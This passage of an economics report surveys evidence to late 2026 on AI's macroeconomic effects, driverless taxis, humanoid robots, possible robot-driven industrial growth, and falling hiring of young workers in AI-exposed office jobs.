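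Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment, most of which estimate an elasticity of substitution between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those estimates include the flexibility firms gain by automating new tasks.

Kording and Marinescu point out that information technology added at most 1 percentage point a year to growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. They also cite a finding that research productivity, the amount each researcher contributes to growth, falls by 8–10% a year. This decline fits saturation, but it would also happen if the easiest discoveries came first.

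All of this evidence is about tools that took over narrow tasks, so the income share of computers may not stay low once AI can do most desk work. American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2026. If AI earns enough to justify this spending, the owners of computers will receive a larger share of income than they have for decades, but many investors in data centres could lose money if the elasticity is low.

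### What has shown up in output by late 2026

So far AI has affected the American economy mainly through this spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because the United States imports about three-quarters of what it buys for them. Including the extra household spending encouraged by rising share prices, the AI boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

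These effects come from demand, and building the data centres would have raised GDP even if AI had made no worker more productive. Furman left productivity out of the simulation and described the signs of a productivity gain so far as "debatable and not large". If the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts planned spending at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, so the effect on demand could continue for years.

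Economists disagree about how much productivity AI has already added, partly because the national accounts have no separate line for it (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*). Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. Furman said in July 2026 that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total over those years (reported in Feng, 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, in Chinese). The same article quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who calculates that total factor productivity has been shrinking in 2026.

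In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI. They expect a large and lasting effect later. In the meantime, demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other goods enough to raise overall inflation, so households that never use AI are paying for some of the boom.

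A small effect after four years could mean that AI is already reaching its limits, or that most firms hardly use it. Experiments cited by Kording and Marinescu found productivity gains of 15–56%, while Americans in a 2024 survey reported saving time equal to about 1.4% of all working hours. In a survey of American executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*) found that many firms had adopted AI but few used it deeply, which points towards limited use. The executives also perceived larger gains than the measurements showed.

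Furman estimates that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and are gaining a lot from it. Most of the others have barely started, and some have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. Jones and Tonetti cite forecasts for the next decade that range from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Physical bottlenecks cannot explain why firms with similar work get such different results, so most of the shortfall up to 2026 probably comes from slow adoption.

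## Driverless vehicles and general-purpose robots

Forecasts in which output hits a ceiling mostly assume that physical work will stay scarce for a long time. Driverless vehicles and general-purpose robots test this assumption because they have to work in streets, warehouses and homes instead of fenced-off cells on a factory floor.

### Why moving is harder than calculating

Moravec's paradox is that movements people find easy are hard for machines. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to people even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people find it hard.

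Clearing a table is hard to automate because a cup may be full, wet or stuck to the surface, and a robot has to judge its grip in a fraction of a second. A wrong grip can break the cup, whereas software that writes code can run the program, read the error message and try again with almost nothing lost. AI also learned to write from trillions of words already online, but there was no comparable record of how hard to squeeze a cup. Factory robots avoid most of these problems because engineers make every part arrive in the same position.

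Driving is easier to automate than clearing a table, because a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and roads have markings and rules. Even so, Waymo, which grew out of the self-driving project Google started in 2009, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 commercial robotaxis, or driverless taxis, worldwide at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of the year, which would mean doubling its fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

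Waymo's robotaxi service reached 14 American cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In November, Uber began testing driverless cars in the San Francisco Bay Area with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro. The companies plan to open the service in early 2027 and put at least 20,000 vehicles on the road over six years (Gil, 2026, *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*).

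The best public data come from California, whose regulator requires robotaxi companies to report their trips. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. Growth has slowed. September's weekly rate was only 8% above the previous peak, in April, and third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's, partly because Waymo stayed off freeways for more than two months.

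The research firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis accounted for 15% of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026, in Russian).

Driverless cars still need human labour. Waymo's staff helped its Californian cars remotely about 162,000 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The cars also drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard points out that the need for remote help rose with miles driven, so empty miles use staff time as well as electricity. People also have to clean, charge and repair the cars. The Eno Center for Transportation, an American think tank, argues that robotaxis have quite different economics from ride-hailing with human drivers, because buying the vehicles and building the digital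 infrastructure they need involve high fixed costs. With current costs and technology, companies have been able to run robotaxis as fleets in dense areas with fixed boundaries.

The clearest benefit so far is safety. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021–2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. It reports 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

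These comparisons are difficult because companies must report many small bumps that ordinary drivers never mention to the police. The researchers therefore had to judge which incidents a person would have reported, and kept only 64 crashes from Waymo's driverless operation. Waymo's figures for a much longer distance, 271 million miles, agree with the result. The company calculates that it had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). GDP mostly leaves out this kind of gain, and can fall slightly when hospital bills do.

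### What has happened to drivers

Gridwise Analytics (2026), a company that tracks the earnings of Uber and Lyft drivers, studied five American markets with robotaxis. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in these markets completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with a fall of 2.6% nationwide. Hourly pay fell in three of the five markets but rose nationwide. In most of the five, drivers earned more per trip, but Quartz notes that they had to work longer to take home the same amount. Gridwise does not attribute the differences to robotaxis, because fares, seasons and the number of drivers also changed.

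*Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports a later Gridwise analysis, which found that Los Angeles drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Average pay among the remaining drivers can also understate the losses. If some drivers quit because rides became scarce, those who stay share the remaining rides, and their pay falls by less than it otherwise would.

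Stronger evidence comes from Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs a robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Economists used over 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their incomes to compare income changes for drivers affected by the robotaxis with those for similar, unaffected drivers. They found that robotaxis reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9%. In a survey, drivers also reported working longer hours under more stress. The income loss is only a short-run effect in one city, but it is much larger than the 1% that blue-collar routine workers lost on average at Dutch firms that bought factory robots.

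Passengers could also lose during the transition. Castro, Gao and Martin simulated 1.1 million New York trips served by both human drivers and robotaxis. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they warn that service could drop sharply unless companies change how they dispatch cars and keep driving worthwhile for people. If robotaxis take enough of the good trips, human drivers stop working, and there may be too few cars of either kind.

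Driverless trucks are less common than driverless taxis. The American company Aurora began to haul freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Yet Salman (2025) found that new commercial driving licences and truck-driving jobs were already falling more in places more exposed to driverless vehicles. Drivers who remained worked longer hours and were less likely to take out a mortgage than their less exposed neighbours. Hardly any trucks could drive themselves at the time, so these changes probably reflect people's expectations. Automation can therefore hurt an occupation before the machines arrive, because people stop training for it and those already in it become afraid to borrow.

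### Humanoid and warehouse robots

Warehouses already use many robots, and Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth. Most are wheeled machines that carry shelves or packages along prepared routes. General-purpose robots are meant to do a wider range of tasks in places designed for people. Many are humanoid, with two arms and a roughly human shape.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies have shipped. For the first half of 2026, the counts differ by a factor of two.

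| Source of the count | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | more than 30,000 by Chinese companies |
| Committee of 100, a Chinese industry body | more than 40,000 by Chinese companies |

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the first three counts, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the fourth. The Committee of 100's report describes this as routine deployment at scale. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives the same number but describes robots on trial factory lines. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Counterpoint added more than 16,000 for the third quarter and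 attributed most of the growth to theme parks, shops and public venues.

Shipment figures can overstate how many robots are doing useful work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing useful work. Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, estimates that factories account for half of Chinese demand, and exhibitions and demonstrations for a fifth.

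The best-documented case is the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Georgia, where Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates since 2024. Agility lists three robots at GXO. Over two years, 100,000 crates is about 140 a day, which one person could probably move in an hour or two, though neither company has published how many hours the robots worked. Agility reports about 98% accuracy while the robot is on task, which at 100 crates an hour would mean two mistakes an hour for somebody to correct.

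Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. Its largest order is worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, or about $100,000 per robot per year. If a warehouse worker costs $25 an hour including benefits, a robot at that price has to replace 4,000 hours of work a year, or two full-time jobs, before it saves money. GXO's chief executive has said the company has not yet made a return on its humanoid robots but expects to in a couple of years.

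Robots do better when the task is narrow. In an eight-hour trial in China, a robot from the company PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time for making a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Such work is closer to traditional factory automation than to a robot that could clean a house.

### How much physical work costs

Approximate figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2023 employer survey of jobs and pay show how much workers earn in total in the occupations that driverless vehicles and robots might take over.

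| Occupations in the United States | Workers | Average yearly pay | Total pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, warehousing and other transport | 13.8 million | $47,000 | $650 billion |
| Construction and mining | 6.2 million | $62,000 | $380 billion |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 4.4 million | $37,000 | $160 billion |
| Care aides and other healthcare support | 7.1 million | $37,000 | $260 billion |

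The total is about $1.45 trillion, or 5% of GDP. Heavy-truck drivers account for only about $115 billion of it. The survey does not cover self-employed people, so it misses most Uber drivers and many builders. Cooks, factory workers and repairers would add more than $1 trillion.

By the rule based on Hulten's theorem, doing this work at 30% lower cost would add about 1.5% to GDP. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people could do entirely from home during the pandemic earned 46% of all wages. That share would be about $4.6 trillion in 2023, roughly three times the amount paid for the manual work considered here. By this measure, automating knowledge work offers a larger direct saving. But the rule leaves out that robots could build more robots, which is the main reason to expect a much larger gain from them.

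### Could robots multiply themselves?

*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI and robots could accelerate industrial growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, so that people with little training can do skilled physical work. Next, robots take over the factories, including those that make robots. Finally, machines build things at the scale of molecules. The essay estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled, so growth would keep accelerating.

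Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tries to calculate the speed of the second stage without assuming any new technology. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder starts from official tables that record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the machines and buildings it used. The fastest possible growth comes from putting everything back into production. For a single industry that makes its own machines, the calculation is:

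growth rate = (1 − materials per unit of output) ÷ (equipment per unit of yearly output) − wear

Suppose every $1 of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and needs 80 cents' worth of equipment, 6% of which wears out each year. The growth rate is then 0.6 ÷ 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.69 a year, and output doubles in a year. These numbers are invented, but Binder gets about the same doubling time from the real tables. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months.

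Today's economy grows far more slowly than one with general-purpose robots could, because it lacks the workers to staff many more factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could staff the factories, investing much more would be profitable.

However, manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to build, according to Körding and Marinescu's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. In the invented example, if half of the equipment were buildings that had to be paid for 25.6 months before use, the doubling time would lengthen from 12 months to about 21. Binder also finds that the doubling time stays below two years even with building delays. The delay is therefore a weak objection to the idea itself but a good reason to doubt that output could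 double every year.

Energy could slow growth more. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that factories powered by solar panels could not copy themselves as quickly as the essay claims. If a panel took a year to generate the energy used to make it, and all the energy went into making more panels, the energy supply would double in about eight months. If only a third went into panels, because the rest ran robots and steelworks, doubling would take about two years. Binder also expects doubling times closer to two years than one if the economy stopped burning fossil fuels.

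Binder argues that minerals matter less. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even large increases in its cost would not slow growth much, though cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Some tasks might also be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it. This assumes that displaced accountants and drivers could all learn the remaining task, and that the task requires little besides labour.

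Binder expects a slow start even if AGI arrived today. Robots and the tools to make them are scarce, so overall production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might hire more people while the boom lasted. Binder's calculation measures physical output, not GDP. A hundred times as many machine parts would not be worth a hundred times as much money, so the results cannot be compared directly with Barnett's estimate for remote work.

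The arithmetic looks plausible, but it applies only once machines can do practically all the work in mines, power stations, building sites and factories, because a robot that does 90% of an electrician's job still needs an electrician nearby.

### Does software hold robots back?

Binder argues that robots are held back by poor control rather than poor bodies. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so machines can do skilled physical work when a person controls them. Amputees have also farmed and welded with two metal fingers worked by a cable. Robot bodies are also getting cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

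People can operate robots from a distance entirely through a computer, so this counts as remote work. An AI that could do all remote work could therefore control robots. But this makes automating all remote work much harder than automating work on spreadsheets and contracts, and an AI that takes over most office jobs might still operate robots clumsily.

Progress in AI seems to carry over to robots. Developers now train robots to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with methods similar to those behind chatbots, using recordings of people doing the tasks by remote control. Amazon has built a large AI model for controlling robots and runs it on 500 of them, according to HumanoidMegaHub.

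Hardware and money still matter, more than Binder's example suggests. In that example, a $30,000 robot replaces a person earning $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks, which requires it to work 168 hours a week at human speed with no repairs. If it worked 40 hours a week, it would need about 25 weeks, and if it were also half as fast as a person, about a year. That would still be a good investment, but nobody has published evidence that a humanoid can work so reliably.

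Robotaxis have spread slowly even after the software worked. Waymo has driven without anyone at the wheel since 2020, yet six years later it had only about 4,000 cars. It had to win permission from regulators, buy expensive vehicles and prepare each city. Robots for private warehouses would need fewer permits, and humanoid shipments are growing much faster than Waymo's fleet did. If makers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled this every year, they would pass 10 million a year in 2034. If shipments quadrupled every year, close to the recent pace, they would reach that level in 2030. Both dates assume that the robots become useful enough for customers to keep buying them.

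Software is probably the main limit on what robots can do now. Once the software is good enough, factories, permits and prices would limit how quickly robots spread. If so, automating knowledge work would bring much of the gain from automating manual work sooner than otherwise, but still after a delay of several years. Part of the gain from robots would then come from automating knowledge work, because it would depend on AI first learning to do what engineers and programmers do. Displaced office workers could also rely on physical jobs for only a few years.

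### Who would lose

Truck driving is one of the better-paid jobs open to Americans without a degree. The median heavy-truck driver earned about $54,000 in 2023, compared with about $37,000 for people who stock shelves or move goods by hand and about $34,000 for home care aides. Women make up fewer than one in ten truck drivers but more than eight in ten home care aides. The losses from driverless trucks would therefore fall mainly on men, and the losses from robots that could care for people would fall mainly on lower-paid women.

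Immigrants are likely to lose most from driverless taxis. Many rely on driving because they can do it without an employer recognising their foreign qualifications or experience. In New York, about nine in ten app-based drivers were immigrants in 2018 and one in six had a four-year degree, the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich found in a study for the city. London has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). Driverless taxis arrived there in September 2026.

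Many drivers have borrowed to buy their cars, so they would have to keep paying for a vehicle that earns less. American companies usually treat drivers as independent contractors, which generally leaves them without ordinary unemployment insurance. Riders benefit from safer and perhaps cheaper trips, but Quartz points out that the fares go to Alphabet instead of to drivers who spend their income in the same city.

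Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's robotaxis, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). If robotaxis are to save money, there will be fewer of these jobs than there are drivers. Other drivers could move into warehouses, construction or delivery, where pay is often lower and robots may later replace workers too.

Moving to a better-paid occupation would be harder. In *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026), Petrova, Schubert and colleagues found that Americans have become much less likely to make such a move since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. People who expected to earn less over their lives also spent less on housing and education, and were more likely to vote for populist candidates. Some of them had never lost a job to a robot, so compensation limited to displaced workers would not reach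 them.

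## Young workers in office jobs since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months it had reached offices across the world, whereas robotaxis and humanoid robots have reached only some cities and warehouses. Any losses among knowledge workers should therefore be starting to show up in employment records, and they seem to for young workers. American firms now employ fewer people in their early twenties in the jobs that AI is best at, while the number of older people in those jobs has held up. Economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

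### Payroll records for millions of workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised in August 2026 with data through June 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted full-time workers at the firms that appeared in the records every month since January 2021, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month.

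Payroll records arrive quickly and are detailed enough to identify groups such as software developers aged 22–25. But the sample has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants, to represent the whole country. About 30% of job titles were missing, and the economists filled in what they could from other months of the same worker's record.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured AI exposure with scores that Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 read descriptions of the tasks in each occupation and judged whether AI could halve the time each one takes. A task scored 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of which scored 1 and two of which scored 0.5, would have an exposure of 0.5. Brynjolfsson's team sorted occupations into five groups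 by exposure. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while stock clerks and home health aides are in the two least exposed.

### What happened to young workers

AI has not caused widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

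Workers aged 22–25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. The same calculation gave 15% on data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but those figures are not comparable with the 19% because they came from a statistical model that adjusts for changes at each firm.

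Experienced workers show no such gap. In the same two exposed groups, employment of people aged 35–49 grew by about 10%.

The loss is large for young workers but small for the economy. In November 2022, people aged 22–25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, according to the monthly tracker the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP. About 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs amount to roughly 0.9% of the sample's jobs.

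Firms reduced these jobs by hiring less, not by firing more. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their employers. Among young workers, this fall was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. A firm's group of 22–25-year-olds can shrink quickly without any dismissals if the firm hires too few people to replace the many who turn 26 each year. Most of those who lost out were therefore people the firms never hired.

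The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts conversations with its model Claude by occupation and by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the AI. In occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22–25, about 4 points lower for those aged 26–30, and little different for older workers. Where people mostly worked with the AI, employment of workers aged 41–49 grew about 2 points faster. This pattern is the study's best evidence on whether AI caused the losses, because a general slump in office work would not obviously be worse in occupations where people hand more tasks to Claude.

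Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and which is the main thing new graduates offer. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which is harder for AI to copy. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only reflect education.

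Pay hardly changed. Average pay could hide a fall in individual pay, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with its better-paid staff, so the economists looked separately at new recruits and people who stayed with the same firm. Those who stayed in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises, whatever their age, and young recruits' starting pay had no clear link with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. Firms may also take years to adjust salaries.

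### How much of the gap comes from AI

The main rival explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

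The measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how much the 2022 rate increases hurt software companies. Still, excluding technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result. Interest rates explain the gap in 2026 poorly, though they explain its early growth better.

In the same reply, the economists report that after adjusting for overall changes at each firm, the decline became significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors caused at least part of the earlier decline. The 19% figure covers the whole period since November 2022, so it probably overstates the effect of AI.

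The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22–25 at firms that have been in the data since 2018. Each row adjusts for a different rival explanation, except the last, which adjusts for three of them at once.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
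| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education matters most. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from anything else that has hurt graduates since 2022, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But the adjustment could also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI may be best at the things colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates of 9 and 18 points as two ends of a range. Education cannot explain the whole gap, since exposed jobs also did worse among occupations that employ few graduates, where the gap extends to workers up to the age of 30.

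By mid-2020, employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, because office staff could work from home during the pandemic. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and relative employment has since fallen to about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. If the decline were only the end of the pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level. A slower change that was already reducing demand for young office workers is harder to rule out.

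Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey's gap could be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 21 and 23 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau counts immigrants may explain some of the disagreement. The gap in white-collar industries is therefore fairly well established, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole country.

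A general hiring freeze could produce a similar pattern without AI. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so people enter them later, and a freeze would hit workers aged 22–25 hardest in those jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18–21. AI has probably caused part of the gap, and that part has probably grown since 2024, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it is a quarter of the gap or most of it.

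### Studies that find little or no effect

Denmark has some of the best records for testing this because its official registers cover every worker's pay and employer. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked these registers to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, conducted in late 2023 and 2024. The 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reports that most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers found them useful, but pay and hours did not change in response. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the estimates rule out effects larger than 2% on either, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces.

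This is stronger evidence about cause than the American payroll study, because it measures who uses AI. But its results run only to late 2024, two years after ChatGPT, when the American gap had just become clear at the level of firms. An average for workers of all ages can also hide a loss among the youngest, as it does in the American data. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary from RFBerlin, the institute that published the paper, adds that AI may help workers move into better-paid occupations.

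The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measures how much the mix of occupations across the whole American labour market has changed since ChatGPT. Its measure is roughly the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. If clerks fell from 10% to 8% of workers and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the measure would be 2%. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first result, after 33 months, as broad stability. In a 2026 update, the Budget Lab found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than it did after earlier technologies arrived, but on a similar path, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The Budget Lab also found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment.

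The loss in the payroll records would barely change the Yale measure. Even if all the missing jobs, about 0.9% of the total, had moved from exposed occupations to others, the measure would rise by less than one percentage point. The Yale result is good evidence against mass displacement, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not find either, but it provides little evidence about people in their early twenties.

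Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a third study in March 2026. They scored occupations by the share of tasks that people were already doing with Claude, a narrower measure than the share AI could do. The average score was 17% and the highest about 75%. Using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they did find a fall in hiring. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that entry into the most exposed occupations has dropped by about 14% since 2022 for workers aged 22–25. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and the survey includes few young people who start a new job in any one month, but the result is in the same direction as the payroll records,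 which are a separate source.

In *Generative AI*, published by France's central bank in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in other occupations. Fewer contracts have ended as well, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. Interest rates also rose in Europe in 2022, so the French data do not cleanly separate the effect of AI from that of higher rates.

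Young graduates' unemployment has not risen with the fall in hiring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when a new class looks for work. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but were not searching added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

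This evidence is the most serious challenge to the claim that AI is hurting graduates, because it covers the people who would be affected. But it doesn't show whether graduates are taking worse jobs. When dial telephones eliminated operators' jobs, young women's employment rate held steady because many of them became waitresses or typists. A similar shift would explain both the flat unemployment rate and the growth that payroll records show in jobs less exposed to AI.

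### Has AI slowed pay growth?

In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI was holding back American wages, based on Edlich and Slok (2026), *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which the investment company Apollo published in July. They followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counted those that scored at least 50% in Anthropic's usage data as highly exposed. After 2023, inflation-adjusted pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in these occupations than in the others. They found no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok concluded that firms were benefiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

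The evidence for this is thin. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, as 冯 notes in a Chinese-language account of CNBC's coverage. The employment estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth, so it doesn't show that firms spared jobs. The most striking figure, a 24% loss for service workers, comes from about two dozen occupations, only a few of which can have been highly exposed. The official pay data also combine three years of surveys, so they are a poor guide to recent changes.

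Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, argues that if AI makes software cheaper, firms could spend the savings elsewhere and push up pay in other jobs. Programmers would then fall behind even if their own pay had not dropped. Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has affected the pay of any industry or group, but thinks evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs is growing.

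Edlich and Slok found lower pay and no loss of jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs and almost no change in pay. The payroll records Brynjolfsson and colleagues used are more reliable on pay, because they follow the same people's salaries over time. AI could still lower pay later. Acemoglu expects its effect on American workers to eventually appear more in wages than in employment.

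### The American labour market in late 2026

The losses among young workers come at a time of low unemployment. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the figures for September and October (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*).

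Unemployment can fall while hiring stalls because an ageing population and lower immigration reduce the number of new jobs needed to keep people employed. Firms are also laying off very few workers. Berger (2026) reports in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that new claims for unemployment benefits were below 200,000 a week in September. Few layoffs help people who already have a job, but weak hiring hurts those looking for their first one, with or without AI.

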